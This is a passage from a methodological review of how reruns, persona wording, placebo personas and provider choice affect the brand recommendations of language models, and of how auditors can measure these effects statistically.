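The direct evidence on accounts is weak. AdLift's *LLM Brand Consistency Research* (2026), a white paper from a marketing company, compared logged-in and logged-out answers in more than 1,530 pairs. On average, 90.4% of the brands in the smaller set also appeared in the larger one. For sets of equal size, that corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of about 0.82, far above the 0.50 to 0.61 for reruns with no account. Logging in can't make answers more alike than plain reruns are, so AdLift must have used easier prompts or counted brands differently,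 and its figure doesn't show how much accounts matter.

Chance alone could have produced most of the variation SparkToro saw. The runs by Jack and colleagues used developer interfaces, with no personal history, and the ten-brand example shows that an overlap like theirs would make exact repeats very rare. User context probably added some variation, but these data don't show how much.

### Noise within a question and noise between questions

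Even a perfectly consistent model would leave an auditor with some uncertainty, because the results depend on which questions the audit includes. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two. Prediction noise is the variation between a model's answers to the same question, which makes it another name for rerun variation. Data noise comes from having chosen one set of questions when another would have served equally well. For a result A on a question x, the total variance is the sum of the two parts:

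Var(A) = Var(E[A | x]) + E[Var(A | x)]

The first term is the variance between the questions' average results, and the second is the average variance between reruns of one question.

Wang illustrates data noise with two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions and never change their answers, so there is no prediction noise. One gets 50 right and the other 52. The difference is unconvincing because the choice of questions gives a score near 50 a standard deviation of about 5.

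For recommendations, suppose that HubSpot appears in 80% of answers to half of all software questions and in 20% of answers to the other half. Its overall rate is 50%. The variance between questions is 0.09 and the variance between reruns is 0.16. An auditor who asks ten randomly chosen questions once each will estimate the overall rate with a standard error of 16 percentage points. Asking the same ten questions 30 times each lowers the error to 9.8 points, and no number of further repeats can bring it below 9.5. With 300 different questions asked once each, the number of requests is the same and the error is only 2.9 points. (That design has a drawback of its own, since without repeats the auditor can't measure rerun variation.)

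Comparing two conditions on the same questions removes much of the data noise, because a question that favours HubSpot does so under both conditions. On HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two typical models must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant if each model answers each problem once and the results aren't compared problem by problem. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging over many answers lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. A persona audit can reduce noise in the same way by giving the model identical requests under every persona.

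Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons of this kind, so repeated runs are often worthwhile. But those tests had right and wrong answers, and a persona's effect may well vary more between product categories than one model's advantage over another varies between programming problems. If so, adding categories would help more than adding runs.

### How many runs are enough

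The error that rerun variation adds to an estimated average falls with the square root of the number of runs, so four times as many runs halve it. Individual answers stay just as variable, so a buyer who asks once still gets one random answer, however precisely an auditor has measured the distribution.

Repeating a prompt also doesn't correct an error that recurs in every run. *The Dice Roll Method* originally counted brands by searching answers for strings of letters, and found the accounting firm EY in 2,912 of 3,750 answers, partly because "ey" also occurs in words such as "they" and "money". Correcting the matching reduced the count to 437.

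The same paper shows why no standard number of runs suits every audit. Its first version gave fixed reliability tiers for repeated brand queries: 0.58 with five runs, 0.74 with ten and 0.81 with fifteen. The second version withdrew them because they came from synthetic data, which a step in the analysis notebook had substituted for the study's files.

The recalculated figures show that fixed tiers would have been a bad idea even with real data. The paper measures reliability with a coefficient G, which expresses how well average results from *n* runs tell the compared conditions apart:

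G = σ²_cell / (σ²_cell + σ²_rerun / *n*)

Here σ²_cell is the true variance between conditions, and σ²_rerun is the variance between repeated answers in the same condition. The outcome is the logarithm of the number of brands in an answer. For 250 different questions put to three models, σ²_cell was 0.414 and σ²_rerun was 0.080, so one run gave a G of 0.84 and five runs gave 0.96. Questions about different industries naturally produce different numbers of brands, so they are easy to tell apart.

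The second dataset contained five versions of one question about Valentine's gifts, four of which named a male or female recipient. The average number of brands in Gemini's answers differed very little between versions. The variance was 0.006 between versions and 0.082 between runs, so five runs gave a G of only 0.27 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.52). A persona audit looks much more like this case, since it also makes small changes to a single request. Five runs per persona could be nearly useless for comparing a husband with a wife, even if they are plenty for ranking industries.

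The paper now recommends a pilot study instead of the tiers. Setting G to 0.80 in the formula gives the required number of runs, *n*, as four times the rerun variance divided by the variance between conditions. The gift question needs an estimated 56 runs, but the upper limit of that estimate is infinite because the versions may not differ at all. In three other collections of answers, the observed reliability matched the method's prediction in 37 of 39 cases.

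The paper also simulates how often an auditor would detect a difference between two particular conditions, using one prompt on one model. It measures the effect with Cliff's δ, the probability that an answer from one condition names more brands than an answer from the other, minus the reverse probability. With five runs per condition, an auditor would detect a large effect (δ = 0.474) 15% to 23% of the time. Detecting a large effect 80% of the time takes 15 to 25 runs per condition, and a medium effect (δ = 0.33) takes at least 30. Pooling eight prompts and three models into one test raises the chance of detecting a medium effect to 97% with five runs each, if the effect is similar across them.

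These numbers are rough guides for persona research because they measure how many brands an answer names, and a persona could replace every brand on a list without changing its length. The data come from the author's research group, and the author is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, which sells a product that uses the protocol. The pilot rule is ordinary statistics, though, and an auditor can apply it to any numerical outcome, such as whether a particular brand appears.

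## Persona content and the wording that carries it

Repeated runs can show that two personas lead to different recommendations, but not why. The difference could come from what the personas say about the buyer or from how they are worded. For example, "I'm a solo founder" and "I run a company by myself" give the model much the same information in different words. If they lead to different lists, some of the apparent effect of being a solo founder comes from the researcher's choice of words.

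Running each prompt more times doesn't remove the effect of wording. Suppose the share of answers that name HubSpot varies between equally good descriptions of the same buyer, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If a researcher writes one description for each of two personas, the gap between their shares has a standard deviation of about 14 points, even when the personas themselves make no difference. Running each prompt 1,000 times only measures the gap between those two descriptions more precisely. Averaging over five descriptions per persona reduces the standard deviation to about 6 points.

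Writing several descriptions is therefore one control. A researcher can also add a neutral condition, which leaves the persona out or replaces it with something uninformative. Placebo personas state a fact that shouldn't matter, such as a house number, to show the effect of extra text alone. The need for such controls was already clear in 2023, when *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* gave demographic personas to seven models and found that prompt formulation strongly influenced the results.

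### Rewording the request

The closest evidence on brands concerns the wording of the request, not of the persona. In their paraphrase study, Jack and colleagues started from about 20 commercial requests and wrote about five variants of each. They ran every variant 20 times on GPT-5.4 mini (at low and high reasoning effort) and on Claude Sonnet 4.6 (at low effort), for roughly 6,000 answers. Some variants made only cosmetic changes, using a synonym ("top CRM" for "best CRM") or a different sentence form ("recommend a CRM"). Others added a constraint, such as a country or a type of customer.

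Answers to cosmetic variants of the same request had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.288 (95% confidence interval 0.215 to 0.361), compared with 0.50 to 0.61 for reruns of one prompt. When the variants added a constraint, the similarity was 0.135 (0.098 to 0.175). For lists of equal length, a cosmetic rewording replaced about 55% of the brands and an added constraint about 76%. More reasoning effort changed these similarities by no more than 0.05. A large change is reasonable when the new wording narrows the request, since a small start-up may need different software from a bank, but it is harder to justify when the only change is from "best" to "top".

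Limy's *Prompt Sensitivity Report*, an undated company report, found a much smaller effect. Limy wrote ten near-identical phrasings for each of four sportswear topics. Two answers from the same provider overlapped less when the phrasings differed than when they were the same, by 0.04 for running shoes and 0.09 for each of the other three topics.

| | Jack and colleagues | Limy |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | About 20, for business software, professional services and consumer products | 4, all for sportswear |
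| Systems | 3 model cells from 2 companies | OpenAI, Gemini, Perplexity and Google AI Mode |
| Answers | About 6,000 | 750 |
| Overlap, same wording | 0.50 to 0.61, from 50 other prompts | 0.48 to 0.66, from the same prompts |
| Overlap, cosmetic rewording | 0.288 | 0.38 to 0.62 |

The baselines may explain part of the disagreement. Jack and colleagues took their rerun figures from a separate set of 50 prompts, although they had 20 answers to every variant and could have measured rerun overlap on those. If models are less consistent on the reworded requests than on those 50 prompts, the gap overstates the effect of wording. Consistency depends on the topic in Limy's own figures, where reruns overlapped by 0.66 for running shoes but only 0.48 for good-value sportswear.

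The rewordings were also of different types. Jack and colleagues give "compare top CRM tools" and "which CRM should I use" as an example of a cosmetic pair. The first asks for several products, while the second may return only one. If the comparison lists five products, including that one, the two answers agree but score only 0.20. Jack and colleagues don't report synonyms and sentence forms separately, so their figure doesn't isolate the effect of synonyms.

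Limy merged sub-brands with their parent companies and removed retailers, which makes agreement more likely. A few famous brands also dominate sportswear, and seven of the 16 brands that came up for running shoes appeared under all ten phrasings. Jack and colleagues used a two-judge count, which adds some noise, but it adds noise to their reruns too.

Limy also found that as many as five brands took first place in one topic, depending on the phrasing. But it gives no comparable figure for repeated runs of one phrasing, so much of this variation may be due to chance.

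Both findings suit the companies that published them. Jack and colleagues work at Unusual, an AI marketing company, and their paper argues that tools that track brands with a fixed set of prompts are unreliable. Limy sells AI-visibility services, and its report recommends tracking brands with several phrasings and repeated runs. Limy's comparison isolates the effect of wording better because its baseline uses the same prompts, but it covers only one market and reports no confidence intervals. For business software, a cosmetic rewording could have an effect well above 0.09 that is still smaller than the drop of more than 0.20 that Jack and colleagues report.

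### When a persona changes the request

The figure for added constraints is more relevant to personas, because many personas contain a constraint. Suppose someone writes, "I'm a UK shop owner. What's the best payroll software?" Besides describing the user, the first sentence limits the request to software that works in the UK, which rules out some products and brings in others.

In the persona audit, Jack and colleagues built ten personas from industry, company size, role and geography, including the owner of a small business in London. Mentioning the UK in a persona could bring the British product BrightPay onto the list, and mentioning Germany could bring in lexoffice. They call this part of the persona effect partly mechanical. Naming a region can have a similar effect without a persona. In the paraphrase study, variants of a request that differed in region or language had an overlap of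 only 0.138 (0.080 to 0.201). That figure combines changes of country with changes of language, so it doesn't isolate the effect of adding "in the UK".

A researcher could separate the effect of the region from that of the rest of the persona by adding only the region to the request. In an invented example, BrightPay appears in 5% of answers to "What's the best payroll software?", in 60% when the request ends with "in the UK", and in 62% when it begins with "I'm a UK shop owner". The region accounts for 55 of the 57 percentage points that the persona adds.

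The same test works for the whole persona. "What's the best payroll software for a shop in the UK?" gives the same facts without saying that the user owns the shop. If its answers overlap with the persona's answers as much as reruns of the same prompt overlap with each other, the model is responding to the facts and the first-person form adds nothing. The persona effect would still be real, because the shop owner does get a different list. But a company that wants to know whether models treat shop owners differently would have learned only that their recommendations change for the UK.

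### Different ways to signal the same group

Researchers have varied the form of a persona more thoroughly in studies outside brand recommendations. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) assigned five open models personas from 15 groups defined by gender and ethnicity. The prompt addressed the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), asked it to think of such a person, or supplied the identity as answers in an interview. It signalled the group with an ordinary description, labelled categories ("a person of gender 'female'"), or a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia". Combining these options gave nine prompt types, each with two alternative phrasings.

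The models wrote self-descriptions and social media biographies, and answered survey questions. To measure stereotyping, the researchers counted marked words, which are words that appear significantly more often for one group than for a reference group. Names and the interview format produced the fewest marked words in self-descriptions. In an extreme case, 98.8% of OLMo-2-32B's self-descriptions were not in English when the prompt used an ordinary description to ask it to think of a Hispanic person. With the same description in the interview format, all were in English. The formats differed much less on the survey questions. For the best-performing model, the average distance from real people's answers was about 0.12 in the interview format with explicit descriptions and 0.14 with most other prompts.

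Lutz and colleagues used two phrasings to compare a change of format with a smaller change of wording. They used a regression to predict how unevenly marked words were spread across the groups. Names and the interview format each reduced this unevenness significantly in all five models, while switching to the second phrasing had no significant effect in any of them. This suggests that a persona's format can matter much more than minor rewording. However, the result applies to models that play a role, and the study tested only two of the many possible phrasings.

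*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) applied this lesson in a study of how models judge texts. It tested all 23 models with and without a demographic profile, then repeated the experiment with an interview-style template.

Models may respond differently when the user, rather than the model, has the persona. Weeber and colleagues compared six cues to the user's persona, including names, stated identities, and earlier conversations written by either a person or a language model. They used five names or conversations per persona and five phrase templates so that their results wouldn't depend on one choice of words. The results for any two cues had a correlation between 0.91 and 0.96, which makes the cues look interchangeable at first sight.

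Such a high correlation mainly reflects differences between the questions. A model recommends a higher salary for a senior job than for a junior one regardless of how the prompt conveys the user's gender. Suppose two groups of users ask ten yes-or-no questions whose rates of "yes" are far apart. If the first group's rate is slightly higher on every question with one cue and slightly lower with another, the rank correlation between the cues is still 0.98, although they lead to opposite conclusions about the groups.

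Whether groups differed significantly depended heavily on the cue. Significant differences appeared in 9 of the 24 combinations of task and attribute with human-written conversations, 1 with names in the system prompt, and 20 with identities stated in the user message. At least one other cue produced exactly the same differences as the human-written conversations in only two of their nine combinations. On two tasks, judging who was at fault in a dispute and writing about political issues, earlier conversations often lowered the results for White users and raised them for Black users, while stated identities did the reverse.

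This agrees with the findings of Tonneau and colleagues. One reason may be that a model treats an explicit statement of identity as a sign that the user wants a tailored answer, as Weeber and colleagues suggest. A solo founder who says so in the first sentence might therefore get a more specialized list than one whose earlier messages reveal it.

### How much of the variation comes from persona wording

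Comparing the effects of a persona's wording and its content requires varying both in one experiment. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) did this with personality questionnaires in *The Unsampled Truth*. They gave 13 open models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, five personas in five wordings each. They crossed these with five task instructions, five wordings of each questionnaire item and five sets of answer symbols, such as 1–5 or A–E, which produced 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125 prompts for every model and item.

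For each cell, they recorded the probability the model gave to each point on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They compared cells using the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other. Each movement is the amount of probability moved multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the scale. If two distributions differ only in that one has 0.2 of the probability on 5 instead of 3, the distance is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.

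The next step was to calculate how much of the total variation each component explains. With *d*ᵢⱼ as the distance between cells *i* and *j*, and *N* as the number of cells, the total variation is

SS_total = (1/*N*) Σ *d*ᵢⱼ², summed over all pairs of cells.

For a component *k*, such as the persona's wording, they then counted only pairs in which both cells use the same version of that component:

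SS_within(*k*) = Σ over versions [(1/*n*) Σ *d*ᵢⱼ², summed over pairs that share the version],

where *n* is the number of cells with that version, here 625. The share that the component explains is

R²(*k*) = (SS_total − SS_within(*k*)) / SS_total.

The share is close to 1 when cells with the same version have nearly the same answers, since SS_within is then small, and close to 0 when holding the component fixed hardly reduces the variation.

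Suppose two personas are each written in two wordings. The first persona always answers 2 under the first wording, and under the second it answers 2 with probability 0.8 and 3 with probability 0.2. The second persona follows the same pattern, but its answers are one point higher. The six distances between the four combinations of persona and wording are 0.2, 0.2, 1, 1, 1.2 and 0.8. Their squares add up to 4.16, so SS_total is 4.16/4 = 1.04. Holding the persona fixed leaves 0.04/2 + 0.04/2 = 0.04, so the persona's share is 1.00/1.04, or 96%. Holding the wording fixed leaves 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so the wording's share is 0.04/1.04, or 4%.

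Schwager and colleagues also calculated an artifact share. They added up the shares of the four components that shouldn't affect the answer, then divided that sum by the sum plus the persona's share. In most models, the artifact share exceeded 50% on most items. It tended to be lower in larger models, but still exceeded 50% on some items at 14 billion parameters. In the smallest models, the choice of persona explained almost none of the variation in answers.

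The artifact share combines four components, and the persona is the fifth. If all five explained equal amounts, the artifact share would be 80%. An item's artifact share can therefore exceed 50% even when the persona explains more than any other single component.

Changing the task instructions and answer symbols affected the answers most, while rewording the persona or the item had the smallest effects for most combinations of model and item. The small effect of persona wording is more convincing because some of the rewordings also changed the content. For example, one persona "procrastinates" on reviewing her finances in the original but has "financial struggles" in a rewording. However, the models were small and had to play a role and choose from a fixed scale. The results may not apply to a request for the best CRM, which has no answer symbols and lets the model name any brand.

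The wording around a persona also mattered in another closed task. *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) tested five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions. It used 41 persona conditions, including one with no persona, under every combination of four persona formats, four task formats and three temperatures. The persona formats ranged from the bare name of the role to an order to adopt an identity and follow it strictly. The task formats asked for the option number alone or with an explanation, with or without a reminder to consider the persona.

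When Guerra-Solano and Li varied one of these settings at a time, the task format generally caused the most instability and temperature the least. Switching from one of the 48 combinations of settings to another changed a persona's accuracy by an average of about 1 percentage point for the most stable model and 6.6 for the least stable. Which persona scored best could also depend on the combination. A researcher who tested only one prompt format might therefore report a ranking of personas that would not hold under another reasonable format.

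Their measure of which questions a persona answers correctly gives much higher figures, but it is very strict. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 53% of the questions that a persona answered correctly under at least one combination were answered incorrectly under another. Even a model that answers a question correctly 99% of the time, independently in each run, has only a 62% chance of getting it right in all 48 runs.

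Temperature probably wouldn't rank as low for recommendations, where several brands may be about equally likely. In Limy's sportswear data, two answers to the same prompt wording shared only about half to two-thirds of their brands, and rewording the prompt lowered that overlap by at most 0.09.

### Placebo personas and neutral conditions

A placebo persona tests whether a model responds to the content of a persona or just to having one. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o and Claude to rate how polite or offensive texts were. Some prompts gave the model a gender, ethnicity, age, occupation and education. Placebo prompts, an idea taken from earlier work on cultural prompts, instead gave it a height, a zodiac sign, a house number, a favourite colour and something it enjoyed. Gender, ethnicity and age had notable effects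 on the ratings in the demographic prompts, which earlier studies had not found.

Placebos are particularly useful when the outcome is a recommendation set. If a house number raised some ratings and lowered others, the changes would largely cancel in the average, but not in a Jaccard similarity. An audit based on overlap could therefore report scattered, meaningless changes as a persona effect, even if no brand gains or loses on average.

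Irrelevant details in a persona can lower a model's accuracy. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. They compared accuracy without a persona to accuracy with instructions such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green". In the worst case, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. They used the lowest score among several irrelevant personas, so chance alone would produce some drop, but it couldn't plausibly produce one that large on tests with hundreds of questions.

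The placebo effect was far smaller in *FinPersona-Bench* (2026), a test of financial agents. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received either a reminder of its assigned persona, a placebo notice that the simulation was for research purposes, or no added text. The estimated probability of the intended persona was 87.3% with the reminder, 62.7% with the notice and 66.5% with no added text. The notice had a small, statistically significant effect on behaviour, but for each persona the reminder changed behaviour about ten times as much. These figures are imprecise because each condition had only five runs. Without the placebo, however, a sceptic could attribute the whole change to the extra text.

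A brand audit could use placebos in the same way. Suppose, again with invented figures, that reruns overlap by 0.55, answers under different house numbers by 0.50 and answers under different buyer personas by 0.35. Irrelevant text would then account for 0.05 of the apparent drop of 0.20, and the content of the personas could plausibly explain the rest. The persona audit by Jack and colleagues had no placebo condition, and its only check on phrasing changed the wording around a single persona. Names would make poor placebos in such an audit. The name Gustavo shouldn't affect answers to algebra questions, but a model may infer gender or location from it, and both can affect what the model recommends.

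Neutral conditions have a similar difficulty because a prompt can be neutral in more than one way. Comparing a persona prompt with one that has no persona shows the combined effect of the persona's content and the extra text. Schäfer and colleagues used the sentence "You are a person of any gender, any race, any age" in one of their neutral prompts, which keeps some of the text but still mentions demographics. Researchers can also try to hold an attribute constant by saying that the user has no preference about it.

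Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, found that this last method often fails. They asked models to choose on behalf of simulated users and changed only the user's attitude to risk or time. This also changed choices that should have been unrelated. For example, a risk-taking user might get a more vividly coloured phone case. When the prompt stated a clear preference, such as a strong liking for muted colours, choices shifted by more than the researchers' threshold of 15 percentage points in at most 3.6% of 477 test scenarios. When the prompt said that the user had no preference, choices shifted that much in 37.7% to 76.3% of scenarios, depending on which of five open models made the choice.

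A buyer persona could bring in unstated attributes in the same way. "I'm a solo founder" may lead a model to respond as if the budget were small, and adding "I have no particular budget in mind" may not prevent this. Stating a definite budget would probably control it better, although in some of Ren and colleagues' tests a stated colour preference also weakened the effect of the user's attitude to risk. To test whether the founder's role matters apart from the money, a researcher would have to vary both and compare founders and procurement executives with the same budget.

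## Provider differences: what changes when another company's model answers

Researchers can change a few words of a prompt and keep everything else the same. Switching to another company's model changes at least six components at once, and an outside auditor can hold only some of them fixed.

### What the word "provider" covers

| Component | What an outside auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Cannot match them across companies, but can test several models from each |
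| Post-training (later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) | Cannot isolate it, except on open models whose developers publish every stage |
| Default settings, such as temperature and reasoning effort | Can set many of them through the API, though "low" effort may mean different things at different companies |
| System prompt | Can give every API model the same one, but cannot see or replace the one in a consumer product |
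| Search tool | Can switch it off, or give every model the same outside tool |
| Version date | Can run all the models on the same days and record their version names |

In their audits, Jack and colleagues kept the system prompt, temperature and tool description constant, but let each model use its own company's search tool.

Most of this control requires the API, whose answers may differ from what consumers see. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each shopping question to a consumer product and, a fraction of a second later, to the same company's API. On average, the two answers shared 12.0% of their cited websites for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini, about half the overlap between repeated requests to the consumer product (26.0% and 29.8%). The models may have differed too. ChatGPT's logged-out page didn't show which model was answering. When asked, ChatGPT gave the name gpt-5.6-luna,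 but the researchers couldn't verify this.

Post-training can change which brand a model favours even if the training data hardly mentions brands. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories and, in a separate conversation, to recommend brands and then pick one. For running shoes, for example, the models usually named Nike but picked Brooks. The most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of the 42 categories.

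To find out when models learn these preferences, Parikh tested three open models whose developers publish a copy after each training stage. The clearest change came from preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. It raised the probability of choosing the typical pick over the typically named brand by 11 to 24 percentage points, though for one of the three models, the brands in sampled answers shifted only at a later stage. In 260,000 training pairs for two of the models, the better answer to a recommendation request named the typical pick only three times.

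The third model was trained on answers that GPT-4o had rated, and its choices moved 8 points towards the options GPT-4o favours (90% interval 2 to 14). A company that trains its model on ratings from another company's model may therefore pass some of that model's preferences on to its own, which would make provider differences smaller.

### How far OpenAI's and Anthropic's recommendations overlap

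*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* compared GPT-5.4 mini with Claude Sonnet 4.6, each at low and high reasoning effort, on 215 commercial prompts. In four batches of runs, the Jaccard similarity between the two companies' recommendation sets averaged 0.349, 0.353, 0.356 and 0.352. The 95% confidence intervals all lie between 0.318 and 0.391, so the figure is reproducible for these two models.

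The paper compares this with the rerun baseline of 0.50 to 0.61, but that baseline comes from single answers, while a companion audit describes the cross-provider sets as pooled. The paraphrase study has a fairer comparison because Jack and colleagues paired single GPT-5.4 mini answers with single Sonnet answers to the same prompt. They found an average overlap of 0.33. For lists of equal length, half the brands differ between the two models, compared with between a quarter and a third between reruns.

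But the two models' lists differ in length. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026), a 37,000-run audit, found that GPT-5.4 mini recommended an average of 3.29 brands per answer and Sonnet 4.76, both at low effort. If every answer had exactly its model's average length, a GPT-5.4 mini answer and a Sonnet answer with an overlap of 0.33 would share about 2.0 brands, and two GPT-5.4 mini answers with an overlap of 0.50 would share about 2.2.

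By this rough calculation, a GPT-5.4 mini answer shares nearly as many brands with a Sonnet answer as with its own rerun. Much of the drop in similarity therefore comes from the extra brands on Sonnet's longer lists. At least some of those extra brands would recur when Sonnet is rerun, because two Sonnet answers would share about 3.6 brands. Switching from GPT-5.4 mini to Sonnet would keep most of the original recommendations and add several new ones.

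The overlap also depends on how well known the brands are. The 37,000-run audit sorted 533 brands into five tiers and measured overlap within each. It also ran Sonnet at low effort with either Anthropic's search tool or Exa, an independent search service, which shows the effect of changing only the search tool.

| Brand tier | Examples | Overlap between companies | Overlap between search tools, same model |
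|---|---|---|---|
| Category leaders | Salesforce, HubSpot | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Established challengers | Pipedrive, Gusto | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Mid-market | Copper, Sentry | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Specialists | Logz.io, Wrike | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Regional companies | BrightPay, Pennylane | 0.47 | 0.50 |

For category leaders, changing the search tool had much less effect than changing the provider, so different search tools probably explain only part of the provider difference. For regional companies, the two changes had similar effects, but this evidence is weak because the provider comparison rests on 13 prompts, with an interval of 0.24 to 0.71, and the search comparison covers few brands. Some of the disagreement in both comparisons is chance, but neither has a rerun baseline for each tier to measure how much. The search tool might also matter more for a model that relies on it more than Sonnet does.

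### Recommendations with no trace in the search log

*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* measures that reliance with a pure-priors share, which it also calls, more accurately, the retrieval-unattributed share. This is the proportion of recommended brands that don't appear in that run's search logs, which contain the search queries, the websites returned, and the titles and snippets of the results.

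| Model | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 11.9% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.0% | 20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.9% | 49.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.1% | 51.8% |

The simplest explanation is that the Claude models more often draw their brand recommendations from training data. This fits a spot check by Parikh, in which the newer Claude Opus 5.5 could search the web but answered questions about all 42 categories without searching. It also moved away from the most commonly named brand in 25 of the 26 categories where the other models did, and kept that brand in 14 of the remaining 16.

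A brand can be missing from the log for other reasons. The model may have received the full text of a page that mentioned the brand, while the log kept only a snippet. A page may have used a different name for the brand, or described a category in a way that led the model to name the brand. Companies also disclose different parts of the search process. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that OpenAI's API lists every page a search returns, while Gemini's lists only sources associated with the answer. If Anthropic's logs contain less of the search material than OpenAI's, its share of brands missing from the log would be higher even if both companies' models relied equally on memory.

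The measure can also miss recall. If a model remembers HubSpot and then searches for "HubSpot pricing", the brand appears in a query and no longer counts as unattributed. This seems to happen often with OpenAI's models. In 50 runs of GPT-5.4 mini at low effort, 110 searches named a brand, and 78 of those were in the first batch, before any results had come back. Unless the user had mentioned those brands, the model must have remembered them. The paper treats these early searches as evidence that OpenAI's models depend on retrieval, but they could equally show a model checking what it remembers.

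*Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026) compares systems with and without search. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, without search, and Perplexity's sonar-pro, which always searches, each answered 250 business and consumer queries five times. Żatuchin, who also wrote *The Dice Roll Method*, looked for ten brands per industry and recorded which one each system named most often.

In February 2026, all three systems had the same top brand for 57.2% of queries. If each had picked from its usual top brands regardless of the query, all three would have matched on only 5.9%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini matched on 74.0% of queries, and each matched Perplexity on about 64%. Search may explain why Perplexity matched the others less often, but its underlying model is different too.

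The 74.0% is also close to the rate at which GPT-5.2's own answers agreed. When Żatuchin split its five answers to each query into groups of three and two, both groups had the same top brand for 78.4% of queries. That figure understates the model's consistency, because such small groups are noisier than full sets of five. Even so, the two companies' models differed much less here than one might expect from the overlap of 0.33. It is easier for models to agree on one favourite from a prepared list than on a whole open-ended list.

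### Company or model size

A more basic problem is that the comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic also mixes model sizes. GPT-5.4 mini is the smaller version of GPT-5.4, while Sonnet is not Anthropic's small model. The overlap of 0.33 might therefore reflect the difference in company, the difference in model size, or both.

The comparison of effort settings doesn't resolve this. Jack and colleagues found overlaps of 0.59 and 0.64 between low-effort and high-effort answers, far above 0.33, but each overlap is between answers from the same model.

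Testing whether the company matters beyond the choice of model requires at least two models per company. Suppose GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini had an overlap of 0.55, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus had an overlap of 0.35. The company would then matter. If the two GPT models also had an overlap of only 0.35, the "provider difference" would just be the difference between any two models.

Jack and colleagues collected data that could answer this. They ran GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 at low effort on the same 50 prompts, 15 times each, but don't report how much the recommendation sets overlapped. They do report the average number of brands recommended per answer, which was 3.29 for GPT-5.4 mini, 4.02 for GPT-5.4, 4.89 for GPT-5.5 and 4.47 to 4.76 for the three Claude models. Sonnet therefore recommends more brands than GPT-5.4 mini, but not more than every OpenAI model. The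 difference in list length accounts for much of the low overlap between Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini, so Sonnet and GPT-5.5 might well overlap more.

They also checked whether two models that both failed to recommend a brand had failed at the same stage: finding it, mentioning it once found, or recommending it once mentioned. Models from different companies failed at the same stage in 95.1% of cases, and models from the same company in 94.9% to 98.3%. These similar rates are weak evidence against a company effect. Neither model had found the brand in 7,313 of the 7,763 cases between companies, and with so many cases of one type, almost any two models would agree.

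The retrieval-unattributed share is the strongest evidence for grouping models by company. Every OpenAI figure is below every Anthropic one, although OpenAI's figures vary with model size, from 11.9% for GPT-5.4 to 29.0% for GPT-5.4 mini at low effort. A difference in logging between the companies could produce the same pattern, since it would also affect all of a company's models.

For ChoiceEval, the audit reported in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) put 2,070 questions on ten topics to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in March 2025. All three models had the same favourite in five of the ten topics, including Tesla for electric cars and Marriott for hotel chains, but they differed in how often they recommended it. Marriott was among the top five recommendations in 77.2% of GPT-4o's answers, 64.4% of Gemini's and 42.5%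 of DeepSeek's.

Rienecker and colleagues also found that the two American models favoured American brands and places more than DeepSeek did. The study tested one model per company and only one Chinese company, so the difference could come from the country, the company or the particular model. The researchers chose the Gemini model because it was widely used, and they warn that it wasn't matched to GPT-4o in capability.

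Parikh comes closer to a proper test, with at least three models from each of 12 companies. For every company, the brand its models picked most often differed from the brand they named most often in 55% to 74% of categories. When Parikh asked all 102 models to choose, recommend or pick a brand, 60% to 69% of the answers to each question went to the top brand in each category. Parikh doesn't report whether two models from the same company agree more often than two from different companies, but a preference this widely shared leaves limited room for company effects on the top choice.

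Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers about AI assistants, while other companies' models did so in 15%. This favouritism didn't extend to other products, and Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome less often than other companies' models did.

The persona audit has the same confound because it also compares GPT-5.4 mini with Sonnet. Jack and colleagues tested Sonnet on only four of the eight prompts they used for GPT-5.4 mini, which they call the main limit on comparing providers.

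### Another task and newer models

Models from different providers also disagree when they only have to score a text they are given. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, gave transcripts of 1,946 earnings calls to seven models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Every model ran at a temperature of 0 with the same instructions and scored each transcript on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk.

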